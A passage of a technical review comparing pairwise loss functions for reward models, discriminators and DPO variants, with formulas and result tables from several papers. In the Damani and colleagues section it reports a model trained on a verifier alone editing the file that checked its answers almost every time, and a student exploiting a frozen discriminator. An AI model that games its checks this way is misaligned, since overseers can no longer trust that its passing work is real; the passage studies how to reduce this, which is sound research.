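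*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) also trains on matched pairs of correct and incorrect steps. It addresses process reward models' tendency to give too much credit to wrong steps, which teaches a language model to reason badly. The paper argues that a correct step only has to outrank the wrong one and that the gap need not be arbitrarily large. This is the traditional argument for a loss that goes flat once the gap is wide enough. Yet the training also includes a curriculum that gradually increases the required gap, which suggests that correct ordering alone was not quite enough.

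### Discriminators that train alongside a language model

A language model trained to get high scores from a discriminator can produce outputs unlike those in the discriminator's training pairs. One remedy is to keep training the discriminator on the language model's latest outputs.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used this approach to train a small "student" model to imitate a "teacher", GPT-5-Chat. They could collect the teacher's text but couldn't see its probabilities. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added layer that outputs a score. The student writes eight responses to a prompt, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The discriminator then trains with the logistic pairwise loss to score the teacher's response above each of the student's.

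When the discriminator was trained first and then frozen, the student learned to exploit it within about 300 steps and wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning.

They also compared two discriminator losses using a 3-billion-parameter student. GPT-4o graded the student's responses, and a score of 50 means they were as good as GPT-4o's own reference answers.

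| Training | Main test set | Average of three other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's responses | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| Discriminator with binary cross-entropy | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| Discriminator with logistic pairwise loss | 48.9 | 47.9 |

Removing the pairwise loss eliminated nearly all the benefit over ordinary fine-tuning, though the differences are small. Ye and colleagues say this loss made the discriminator's training more stable. *Beyond SFT-to-RL* (2026) uses the same loss for models that handle images as well as text, mainly to keep the reward up to date as the language model changes.

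Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, give a theoretical reason for the logistic loss in this setting. Write t(y) for the teacher's probability of giving response y and q(y) for the student's. In a random pair, the teacher gives response A and the student gives B with probability t(A)q(B), and the reverse happens with probability t(B)q(A). The best gap under the logistic loss is the log of the odds, which is

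log [t(A)/q(A)] − log [t(B)/q(B)].

A scorer can therefore fit every pair by giving each response the score log [t(y)/q(y)], plus any constant. The Bradley–Terry model holds exactly here because of how the pairs arise, whereas with human raters it is an assumption that may be wrong.

The hinge loss would give a different reward. Suppose there are only two possible responses and the teacher gives A 80% of the time. This table shows the best gap between A and B as the student changes:

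| Student gives A | Best gap, logistic | Best gap, hinge (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.77 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.39 | 1 |
| 79% | 0.06 | 1 |
| 80% | 0 | anything from −1 to 1 |
| 90% | −0.81 | −1 |

The logistic reward shrinks as the student approaches the teacher, while the hinge reward stays at full strength and then reverses. This contrast would be weaker in practice because both papers use GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. When a group has only two distinct responses, this normalization removes the size of the gap between their scores. With three or more, it preserves the relative spacing of the scores, so the hinge loss can still distort that spacing or create false ties.

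Ma and colleagues kept the logistic loss but changed the pairs used to train the discriminator. A discriminator trained only on the student's latest responses can forget an old mistake that the student may later repeat, so they filled half of each training batch with comparisons from recent steps. The cutting-plane algorithm for structural SVMs similarly keeps old constraints. Across two student models and three AI judges, average scores rose by 1.0 to 2.0 points over the original method, about as much as Ye and colleagues gained by switching losses.

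### When a reward needs a zero

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, chose binary cross-entropy for a discriminator that works together with a verifier, a program that checks whether an output is correct. Training on the verifier alone can produce bug fixes that pass every test but rewrite the whole program. They wanted fixes that also looked like a human programmer's. Their discriminator learns to distinguish human outputs from model outputs that pass the verifier, and the reward is

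V × D,

where V is 1 if the output passes and 0 if it fails, and D is the discriminator's probability that a person wrote it.

This product needs a score with a meaningful zero, which a pairwise loss doesn't provide. Suppose two correct fixes had pairwise scores of 1 and −2. Multiplied by V, the second would earn −2, less than the 0 earned by a fix that fails the tests. Passing the scores through σ would make them positive (0.73 and 0.12), but adding 5 to both scores, which leaves a pairwise loss unchanged, would turn them into 0.998 and 0.95 and remove most of the difference. Binary cross-entropy determines this additive constant. Its ideal discriminator has log-odds of log [h(y)/q(y)], where h is the human probability and q the model's, which is the formula from Ma and colleagues with the constant set to zero. The distillation methods didn't need a loss that determines the constant, because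 GRPO's subtraction removes it when the discriminator's score is the whole reward.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) also rewards resemblance to expert responses, but uses log D as the reward. Multiplying log D by V would cause the same problem as multiplying the raw scores by V. Because D is a probability, its logarithm is negative, so a correct answer would receive a lower reward than a wrong one.

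In the bug-fixing test, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as human ones. In a second test, the model was given arithmetic puzzles and could pass by editing the file that checked its answers. When trained on the verifier alone, it edited the file almost every time, even with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the discriminator, it did so about 1% of the time, although 10% of the example solutions involved cheating.

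Damani and colleagues also tried adding V and D instead of multiplying them. This made little difference for bug fixing, but on the puzzles the product worked much better. A cheating solution that the discriminator recognizes has V = 1 and D close to 0, so its reward is about 1 under the sum and close to 0 under the product.

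## 2023 to 2026: margins added to the logistic loss

Designers can also put a margin inside the logistic loss by subtracting it from the score gap:

−log σ(Δ − m) = log(1 + exp(m − Δ)).

Adding a margin m moves the logistic curve to the right by m. The gradient is now −σ(m − Δ), so a pair whose gap Δ equals the margin still has half the maximum gradient and a loss of log 2, or 0.69. As the gap grows past the margin, the gradient keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

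Sharpening the curve brings it closer to the hinge. With a sharpness of k, the loss is

(1/k) log(1 + exp(k(m − Δ))),

which is never more than (log 2)/k above the hinge loss. These are the values for a margin of 1:

| Score gap Δ | Logistic with margin, k = 1 | Logistic with margin, k = 5 | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.313 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.139 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.037 | 0.610 | 0.6 |
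| −1 | 2.127 | 2.000 | 2 |

The margin also changes what the scores mean. Suppose that raters compare the same two responses many times and prefer one of them with probability p, and that the loss demands the same margin whichever response they choose. The best gap is then wider than the log-odds:

| Probability p | Best gap, m = 0 | Best gap, m = 1 | Best gap, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
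| 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.78 | 3.70 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 3.10 | 5.08 |

With a margin added, the logistic loss still gives stronger preferences wider score gaps, which the plain hinge loss can't guarantee. But σ(Δ) is no longer a calibrated probability unless the scores are corrected afterwards. For a 90% preference, σ(Δ) is 96% with a margin of 1 and 99.4% with a margin of 3.

### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta's researchers brought this loss into reward modeling with *Llama 2* (2023), their report on a family of chatbots. Their raters chose the better of two responses and also graded how much better it was, on a four-point scale. The plain logistic loss ignores these grades. The researchers used them to set the margin, much as structured prediction had set margins by the size of the error. They tried two sets of margins on the reward model for helpfulness and measured how often it agreed with raters on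 held-out pairs:

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small margins | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | |
| Large margins | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Accuracy with no margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy with small margins | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Accuracy with large margins | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

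The average gain is only half a point. The test set had 1,000 comparisons from each of at most 14 batches, so each average has a standard error of at least 0.4 points. The differences between the three models are more reliable than that because all three were tested on the same pairs. The gain is larger on the clearest pairs, which the researchers consider the most important for improving the chatbot.

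As a side effect, the margin pushed scores toward two extremes, and the large margins did so more strongly. The researchers warn that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift and recommend more work on calibration.

A year later, Meta dropped the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the improvements diminished as the data grew, but gives no figures. One possible explanation is that, with enough comparisons, a model trained with the plain loss learns which responses are far apart in quality without a margin. Another is that the pairs changed. While Meta was collecting data for Llama 2, the chatbot improved and its responses became harder to tell apart, so a growing share of pairs fell into the lowest grade, where the margin is zero.

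### Margins and weights

Multiplying the loss by the strength of the preference is another way to use the grades. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared this with a margin. Their scaled loss is

−w log σ(Δ),

where the weight w is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Their margin loss uses the same three numbers for m.

The two losses affect different pairs. This table shows the size of the gradient for a pair graded "much better":

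| Score gap Δ | Plain | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.998 | 2.858 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.953 | 1.500 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.142 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.047 | 0.007 |

A weight of 3 triples the gradient for every pair, so it matters most for pairs that the scorer has in the wrong order. A margin hardly changes the gradient for those pairs, because it is already near its maximum. The margin mainly affects pairs in the right order, whose scores it keeps pushing apart. When the score difference is far beyond the margin, a margin of 3 multiplies the gradient by about 20 (e³).

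Weighting a pair changes its best gap only when raters give the pair different weights. If 70% call A much better (weight 3) and 30% call B slightly better (weight 1), the weighted votes are 2.1 to 0.3, and the best gap rises from 0.85 to 1.95.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 6,766 pairs. Three to five people judged most pairs, and the team discarded those on which the judges disagreed widely or showed no overall preference. The team tested the resulting scorers on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The second column of results is for scorers that started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. That model scored 93.0 by itself.

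| Loss | From the language model | From the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss did best from both starting points, and the margin helped little or not at all. Wang and colleagues suggest that the scaled loss has an advantage because it doesn't assume that the scores must differ by at least the margin. Their smallest margin was 1, whereas Meta's was 0. The scaled loss's lead is modest, though, and they reported each model's best RewardBench score among up to four checkpoints, so they used the same benchmark to select checkpoints and to compare the models.

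They also tried all three losses in DPO, with nearly the same results. The scores were 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a test with an AI judge, and each could be off by nearly 3 points. The margin may have made so little difference because of its units. In DPO the score gap is βρ, where ρ is how far training has widened the log-probability gap, and the best β for the margin version was 0.001. Reaching a margin of 3 then requires a ρ of 3,000, which fine-tuning is very unlikely to produce on responses of about 250 words. Every pair stays far below its margin, so its gradient stays close to σ(m). This is 0.73, 0.88 or 0.95 of the maximum for the three grades, so the margin only mildly changes how much each pair counts.

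Some papers use the word "margin" for a weight. To train the reward model INF-ORM, Yang, Qu and Tan (2024), in *INF Outcome Reward Model*, had GPT-4o grade the difference between the responses in each pair and multiplied the pair's loss by that grade. They call this a scaled loss, as Wang and colleagues do. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adopts their formula under the name "Bradley-Terry Loss with Margin", although the formula does not shift the loss curve.

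Yang, Qu and Tan report better performance after changing the weights from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 3 and 10, but don't say how much better. INF-ORM led the RewardBench ranking in December 2024 with a score of 95.1. It also had a larger scoring layer and averaged the parameters of two trained models, so its rank is weak evidence of the loss's effect.

### Margins on a language model's likelihoods

DPO already contains a margin of a kind, as *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) points out. Let G be the gap in plain log-probability between the preferred response and the other, and G_ref the same gap in the reference model. DPO's loss is then

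log(1 + exp(β(G_ref − G))),

a logistic loss on G with a margin of G_ref and a sharpness of β. If the reference model favors the wrong response, this margin is negative, which is why DPO can leave the preferred response less probable than the other. The paper's remedy is to keep the margin from falling below zero.

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) adds a margin on top of the reference model's. The loss is log(1 + exp(m − βρ)), with

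m = α f(quality of preferred response − quality of other),

in the notation of *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey. The quality scores can come from a reward model or from human ratings, f is any increasing function, and α sets the strength of the effect. Suppose f leaves the difference unchanged, α = 1 and β = 0.1. If people rate two summaries 7 and 4, the margin is 3, and the loss reaches its halfway point only when training has widened the log-probability gap by 30. For summaries rated 5 and 4, it does so at 10.

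Setting α to zero gives ordinary DPO, so a comparison with DPO tests the offset directly. On a summarization task with human ratings, the offset version's summaries beat human-written ones more often than DPO's did, on average across sampling temperatures.

*SimPO* (2024) drops the reference model. Its score is β times the average log-probability per token, and every pair has the same margin:

log(1 + exp(m − Δ)), where Δ = β × (average log-probability of preferred response − average of other).

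*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) gives 0.5 to 1.4 as the typical range for m. With m = 1 and β = 2, the halfway point is a difference of 0.5 in log-probability per token. For two responses of 200 tokens, the total difference is 100, so the preferred response must be e¹⁰⁰ times as probable as the other to reach that point. If β grows while m/β stays fixed, the loss divided by β approaches a hinge loss on the difference in average log-probability, which is RRHF's ranking loss with a margin added.

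Raising SimPO's margin made the model order more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares responses to instructions, rose and then fell. A larger margin also lowered the average likelihood of the preferred responses and eventually made the model's writing worse. The large margin language model of 2018, which like SimPO had no reference model or likelihood term, had shown the same pattern.

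*SimPO* measures the trade-off, whereas *The Alignment Paradox* derives a related risk from the gradient. Training continues to favor the preferred response even after it is already more probable, so the model can become extremely confident in it whether or not it is true. This applies to any loss whose gradient never reaches zero, including DPO's, and adding a margin keeps the gradient large for longer.

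### Preferences over preferences

Grades of strength can differ from rater to rater, like any other grades. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, avoid grades by asking which of two preferences is stronger. Suppose the answer is that A beats B more clearly than C beats D. The gap between A and B should then be wider than the gap between C and D, so their method uses the weaker pair's gap as the margin for the stronger pair:

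log(1 + exp(m − Δ_strong)), where m is the model's current Δ_weak.

The two pairs can answer different prompts. The score is DPO's, so each Δ is that pair's βρ.

If the stronger pair has a gap of 2 and the weaker pair 1.5, the margin is 1.5 and the gradient on the stronger pair is −0.38. Without a margin it would be −0.12. Three details keep the training stable:

1. Each update treats the margin as a fixed number. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by shrinking the weaker gap or even reversing it.
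2. The margin has to stay between zero and a chosen maximum. Unlimited margins made the loss fluctuate and sometimes explode. If the model has the weaker pair in the wrong order, the margin is zero and the loss is plain DPO.
3. A slowly updated copy of the model computes the margin, so that it doesn't jump from step to step.

The choice of which preferences to compare also matters. In the "iterative" version, every preference appears equally often as the stronger one. The "random" version draws two preferences at random and trains on the stronger one, so it trains on a preference stronger than 90% of the others about nine times as often as on one stronger than 10%. It therefore gives stronger preferences more weight in addition to applying a margin.

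Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which AI judges have scored every response. The new method used the differences between these scores only to determine which preference was stronger. Two other methods kept the scores, one as margins and one as weights. The third column gives each model's win rate against plain DPO as judged by UltraRM, a larger reward model, and the fourth gives its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2. All figures are percentages or benchmark scores out of 100, averaged over six runs.

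| DPO version | Accuracy on held-out pairs | RewardBench | Wins against plain DPO | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.2 | 75.5 | | 11.7 |
| Margin of 1 | 71.2 | 75.8 | 54.9 | 11.7 |
| Margin from true scores | 71.9 | 77.5 | 61.3 | 12.4 |
| Weight from true scores | 72.1 | 77.1 | 53.7 | 11.0 |
| Preferences over preferences, iterative | 80.0 | 76.7 | 57.8 | 12.3 |
| Preferences over preferences, random | 71.1 | 78.9 | 62.4 | 14.2 |

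The random version produced the best responses, although its lead over the version with margins from the true scores is within the error bars of UltraRM's evaluations. The iterative version ordered far more held-out pairs correctly but produced worse responses. Its accuracy rose on weak preferences and fell on strong ones, and the researchers suspect that it fitted noise in the weak ones. The share of pairs ordered correctly is thus a poor guide to the quality of a DPO model's responses, as it was for SimPO.

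This experiment also reverses the result from HelpSteer2-Preference. Using the scores as a margin produced clearly better responses than using the same scores as a weight, and the two methods were about equally accurate on held-out pairs.

In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences in a sample of 5,000. The random version beat plain DPO 62% of the time, and the version with margins from the true scores beat it 57% of the time. On RewardBench, all the methods were about equal. UltraRM was also trained on UltraFeedback, so it may share the quirks of the training labels. No people made these comparisons, each of which involves reading four responses, so it is still unknown whether people would be more consistent at comparing preferences than at grading.

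Some methods need no extra labels. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, train a reward model for role-playing chatbots and set the margin to the model's own log-probability for the preferred response minus its log-probability for the other. The margin is therefore largest where the model already agrees most strongly with the label, and negative where it disagrees. Like the allowance that Christiano and colleagues made for random answers, this limits the harm from wrong labels but also weakens corrections when the model is wrong. *ChARM* reports rankings 13% better than with the plain loss, but the method also adds new training data, so the margin may not account for all of the improvement.

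### Learning the thresholds from the grades

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object to margins and weights that designers choose by hand. The plain logistic loss follows from an assumption about how raters choose, but a margin of 3 for "much better" is not derived from any assumption about how raters grade. There is no principled reason to prefer 3 to 2, and a designer who changes the grading scale has to tune the numbers again.

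A quick calculation supports them. If σ(Δ − m) were the probability of each grade, the probabilities of all grades in both directions would sum to 1. With Meta's large margins and two equally good responses, they sum to 1.87.

Their replacement is ordinal regression, which Herbrich and colleagues had studied for single items in 1999. Afsharrad and colleagues apply it to the score gap between two responses. With three grades in each direction and "about equal" in the middle, the symmetric version has three thresholds, t₁ < t₂ < t₃, and assumes that

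P(first response gets grade k or higher) = σ(Δ − t_k).

The probability of exactly grade k is the difference between two neighboring values, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the grade that the rater gave. Training adjusts the thresholds along with the scorer. If the thresholds were 0.5, 1.5 and 3, the model would predict the following:

| Grade of first response | Probability at a gap of 2 | Gap with the lowest loss for this grade |
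|---|---|---|
| Much better | 27% | no finite gap |
| Better | 35% | 2.25 |
| Slightly better | 20% | 1 |
| About equal | 11% | 0 |
| Worse (all three grades) | 8% | |

For the top grade, the loss is log(1 + exp(t₃ − Δ)), which is the logistic loss with a margin of t₃. Within this model, Meta's formula can therefore be interpreted as treating every grade as "at least this much better". The ordinal loss also sets an upper limit on the gap for the lower grades. If a rater calls a response slightly better and the gap is 6, the ordinal loss narrows the gap, while a margin loss would still widen it.

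RankNet's target probabilities have a similar effect. Soft labels, one of the methods that Afsharrad and colleagues compare, give each grade a target such as 0.95 or 0.75, but designers have to choose those targets by hand too.

If every gap falls between the right thresholds, the scores can still grow without limit, as under the plain logistic loss, because the thresholds can grow with them. Afsharrad and colleagues prove this and add a penalty on the squared thresholds, which also keeps the scores in a fixed range.

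They tested the symmetric loss, an asymmetric loss with six separate thresholds, and an "all-threshold" loss, which adds a logistic penalty for each threshold based on which side of that threshold the gap should be on. They trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and evaluated them on RewardBench and RM-Bench, a second benchmark for reward models. The first two columns of results are for Llama-3.1-8B trained on HelpSteer2. The next two average all six combinations of model and dataset, and the last gives the number of times each loss came first in the 12 tests.

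| Loss | RewardBench, Llama | RM-Bench, Llama | RewardBench, average | RM-Bench, average | First places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.802 | 0.657 | 0.754 | 0.628 | 1 |
| Scaled | 0.757 | 0.621 | 0.768 | 0.620 | 2 |
| Soft labels | 0.722 | 0.588 | 0.738 | 0.599 | 1 |
| Ordinal, symmetric | 0.843 | 0.651 | 0.785 | 0.638 | 7 |
| Ordinal, asymmetric | 0.809 | 0.616 | 0.751 | 0.601 | 0 |
| All-threshold | 0.820 | 0.658 | 0.753 | 0.607 | 1 |

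The symmetric ordinal loss did best overall, beating the margin loss in nine of 12 tests and tying in one. But its average lead over the margin loss is 3 points on RewardBench and 1 point on RM-Bench, and each figure comes from a single training run. The noise between runs looks large. The asymmetric version has only three more parameters and could have learned the same thresholds, yet it scored over 3 points lower than the symmetric one on both benchmarks. On RewardBench, the scaled loss trailed the margin loss by 4.5 points with Llama and HelpSteer2 but led it by 5.1 with Mistral and the same dataset.

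The ordinal model can also predict the grade itself. On 448 held-out pairs, it chose the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to scorers already trained with the other losses, and the best of these reached 16.1% and 48.7%. They conclude that the thresholds have to be learned together with the scores.

Those rivals were very weak, though. In the full dataset, as Wang and colleagues describe it, about 22% of pairs come out equal and another 33% differ by one grade. If the held-out pairs are similar, always answering "about equal" would be exactly right 22% of the time and within one grade 55% of the time, which is better than every rival on both measures. Long training may be the cause. Wang and colleagues found that logistic scorers overfitted this dataset after one pass, and these were trained for five.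 Thresholds fitted to the inflated score gaps on the training pairs would then be wrong for new pairs.

Wrong grades had little effect on models trained with the ordinal loss. The RewardBench average stayed between 0.808 and 0.846 when the researchers moved grades up or down by one level, even when they did this to every pair. When they replaced a quarter of the grades at random, the average matched the result on clean data.

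### Are the errors 87% smaller?

Afsharrad and colleagues also claim that their loss makes a scorer's mistakes much less severe. They compared it with the plain logistic loss, using Llama-3.1-8B and HelpSteer2, and looked at the RewardBench pairs that each scorer put in the wrong order:

| | Plain logistic | Ordinal, symmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the wrong order | 433 | 282 |
| Average gap on those pairs | 3.827 | 0.501 |
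| Largest gap | about 20 | about 2.5 |

The ordinal scorer's average wrong gap is 87% smaller than the plain scorer's, which the paper takes to mean that the ordinal scorer errs only on close calls and with low confidence. However, the two scorers use different scales, because the penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordinal scores small and nothing comparable limits the plain scores. Dividing all the plain scores by 7.6 would reduce their average wrong gap to 0.501 too, without changing the order of any pair.

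A fair comparison would measure each scorer's wrong gaps relative to its own typical gap, such as its average gap on correctly ordered pairs, which the paper doesn't report for either scorer. But for both scorers, the largest wrong gap is about five times the average wrong gap, which suggests that scale explains much of the difference.

The raw sizes matter if someone reads the plain scores as log-odds, since a wrong gap of 3.8 then means 98% confidence in the wrong answer. But rescaling the scores on held-out data is a standard remedy for overconfidence, and developers often rescale rewards before reinforcement learning, as Meta did for Llama 2. The drop from 433 errors to 282 doesn't depend on scale, so it is much better evidence for the ordinal loss than the raw sizes are. However, the comparison was with a loss that ignores the grades, and it didn't include the margin loss, which uses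 them.

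## 2024 to 2026: hinge and logistic losses compared on reward models

In GRACE, the hinge and logistic losses performed almost equally well on reasoning steps. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison on a large reward model. The team trained Gemma-2-27B, an open chatbot from Google, on about 82,000 pairs with each of eight losses and tested the resulting models on RewardBench. The version trained with the logistic loss led the RewardBench ranking in October 2024.

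In the table, s₁ is the score of the preferred response, s₂ is the score of the other, and γ, t and T are constants. The average weights the four categories equally.

| Loss | Formula | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−Δ)) | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Logistic with temperature | log(1 + exp(−Δ/T)) | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
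| Focal | −(1 − σ(Δ))^γ log σ(Δ) | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | −(1 − 2 max(σ(Δ) − ½, 0))^γ log σ(Δ) | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | max(0, m − Δ) | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | (1 − σ(Δ)^(1−t))/(1 − t), t < 0 | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Margin squared error | (Δ − m)² | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Binary cross-entropy | log(1 + exp(−s₁)) + log(1 + exp(s₂)) | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

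Liu and colleagues conclude that the logistic loss is the best overall. It leads the hinge loss by half a point, and most of that lead comes from very few test pairs. In the chat category, which has only 358 pairs, the logistic loss scores 95.8 and the hinge 94.1, a difference of six pairs. The hinge loss gets about four more of the 740 safety pairs right. Without the chat category, the logistic loss would rank fourth, 0.1 points ahead of the hinge.

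The temperature row helps show how much of this is noise. Dividing the score gap by T only changes the units of the scores, though, like changing the margin, it can still affect training. It lowered the chat score by 1.5 points and raised the safety score by 0.7, almost exactly as the hinge loss did, so the trade-off between chat and safety is probably not specific to the hinge loss.

The paper reports one score per loss and describes one set of training settings. It defines the hinge margin m but doesn't give a value alongside the formula or the results. The margin matters because training started from a pretrained network and lasted only two passes. A different margin or learning rate might have closed or widened the gap.

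Binary cross-entropy is the only loss that did clearly worse than the others, as in GRACE, though most of its deficit is in chat. A likely reason is that cross-entropy labels the lower-ranked answer in each pair bad, even if it is decent. For 73% of the pairs, an existing reward model called ArmoRM scored five answers from a capable chatbot, and the highest and lowest became the pair, so even the lowest may be a decent answer. Whether a response refuses or answers a harmful request is easier to judge without a comparison, which would explain why cross-entropy had the best safety score.

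### Choosing the data

Liu and colleagues also trained the same models with the logistic loss on different sets of pairs. The first row is for a collection that other researchers assembled, and the second is for the pool from which Liu and colleagues selected their own pairs.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier collection, 700,000 pairs | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| Full pool, 378,000 pairs | 91.8 | 92.6 |
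| Selected pairs, 82,000 | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| Selected pairs without overlapping prompts, 77,000 | 93.1 | 94.3 |

Replacing the earlier collection with the selected pairs raised Gemma's score by 5.7 points, about eleven times the difference between the two losses. Selecting from the pool added 1.2 points while using less than a quarter of the pairs.

Part of the selection resembles what a hinge loss does during training. An early version of the scorer already ordered most of the ordinary safety pairs correctly, so the researchers dropped them and kept only pairs with adversarial prompts. Adding all of the adversarial pairs hurt the scorer's general performance, so the researchers kept only those the early version had ordered correctly. That version presumably used the logistic loss, so the final data may suit that loss slightly better than the others.

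The last row of the table shows a new run, made after RewardBench's maintainers warned that about 5,000 training prompts might overlap with test prompts. Removing the affected pairs raised the average by half a point, so the overlap doesn't seem to have inflated the original score, though the new run also used held-out pairs to decide when to stop, which may have helped. The models for all eight losses were trained on the same overlapping prompts, but they may not have benefited equally, since the logistic loss keeps fitting pairs that a hinge would ignore. The paper doesn't repeat the loss comparison on the cleaned data.

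### Unfamiliar prompts and responses

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared hinge and logistic losses on prompts and responses unlike those in training. The data came from UltraFeedback, a large set of prompts answered by 17 language models. ArmoRM supplied the preferences for the 51,200 training pairs and the tests. The first test used other responses to the training prompts, and the second used new prompts. The third and fourth tests used the training prompts and new prompts respectively, with responses from four language models that had written none of the training data.

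Hong and colleagues trained each scorer with four random seeds. The table shows the percentage of pairs that their two smallest models put in the right order. For the last three tests, the percentages are calculated from the paper's rank correlations. The "zero-sum penalty" is their proposed addition to the logistic loss.

| Model and loss | Training prompts | New prompts | New response models | Both new |
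|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, logistic | 81.3 | 80.8 | 75.6 | 75.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, hinge | 81.1 | 80.5 | 75.8 | 75.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, logistic with zero-sum penalty | 81.3 | 81.0 | 76.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, logistic | 84.2 | 84.2 | 78.0 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, hinge | 83.9 | 83.8 | 78.0 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, logistic with zero-sum penalty | 84.2 | 84.2 | 78.1 | 77.9 |

The hinge loss was up to 0.4 points worse on responses from familiar models and equal or slightly better on responses from new ones. Changing the source of the responses lowered every scorer's results by about 5 or 6 points. The result is another near tie, and the listed training settings again don't include the hinge margin.

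Both experiments also largely avoid contradictory labels, where the hinge loss should do worst. ArmoRM labeled all of the pairs in the second experiment and nearly three quarters in the first. It gives each response one score, so its preferences never contradict each other. A comparison using several human judgments per pair would be a harder test for the hinge loss.

### Pairs that look alike to the model

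Two other findings concern the logistic loss itself, and the gradient shows which of them would also apply to a hinge. A reward model's last layer computes the score as w·h + b, where h is the hidden state, the vector of numbers that the network produces for a response. For a pair with hidden states h₁ and h₂, the score gap is

Δ = w·(h₁ − h₂).

The gradient with respect to w is the slope of the loss at Δ multiplied by h₁ − h₂. Its size is therefore

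|slope| × d, where d = ‖h₁ − h₂‖.

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Distance Distracts* that only the first factor measures how wrong the scorer is. The second measures how differently the network represents the two responses. They show that if the network is smooth enough, the gradient for the rest of the network is at most a constant times the same product. Among pairs with nearly the same score gap, they found that gradients still grew with d.

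Two programs that differ by one faulty line have similar hidden states, so ranking them wrongly produces only a small update. The hidden states of a refusal and a detailed answer to a harmful request are far apart. On RewardBench, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and gradients.

A hinge loss changes the slope and leaves d alone. Here are three invented pairs, with a margin of 1:

| Pair | Δ | d | Logistic update | Hinge update |
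|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar programs, wrong order | −1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Refusal and answer, right order, below the margin | 0.4 | 16 | 6.4 | 16 |
| Refusal and answer, right order, past the margin | 2 | 16 | 1.9 | 0 |

Under the logistic loss, the settled pair in the last row has a larger update than the wrongly ordered programs. The hinge loss fixes this but worsens the imbalance between the first two rows, because every pair below the margin has the same slope and only distance determines which has more influence. If the margin were so large that no pair reached it, distance would determine the size of every update.

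Xie and colleagues correct the bias by multiplying each pair's logistic loss by μ/d, where μ is a running average of d. They tested this method, NormBT, with two small base models and two sets of 80,000 pairs. One set was a sample of Unified-Feedback, a large mixture of public preference data, and the other was the cleaned Skywork data.

| Base model and data | Average, logistic | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, logistic | Reasoning, NormBT |
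|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.2 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Unified-Feedback | 74.7 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 76.9 |
| Gemma-2B, Skywork | 78.6 | 80.1 | 77.5 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 80.3 | 81.5 | 67.1 | 74.6 |

(The paper prints 75.2 for the second logistic average, but its four category scores average 74.7.)

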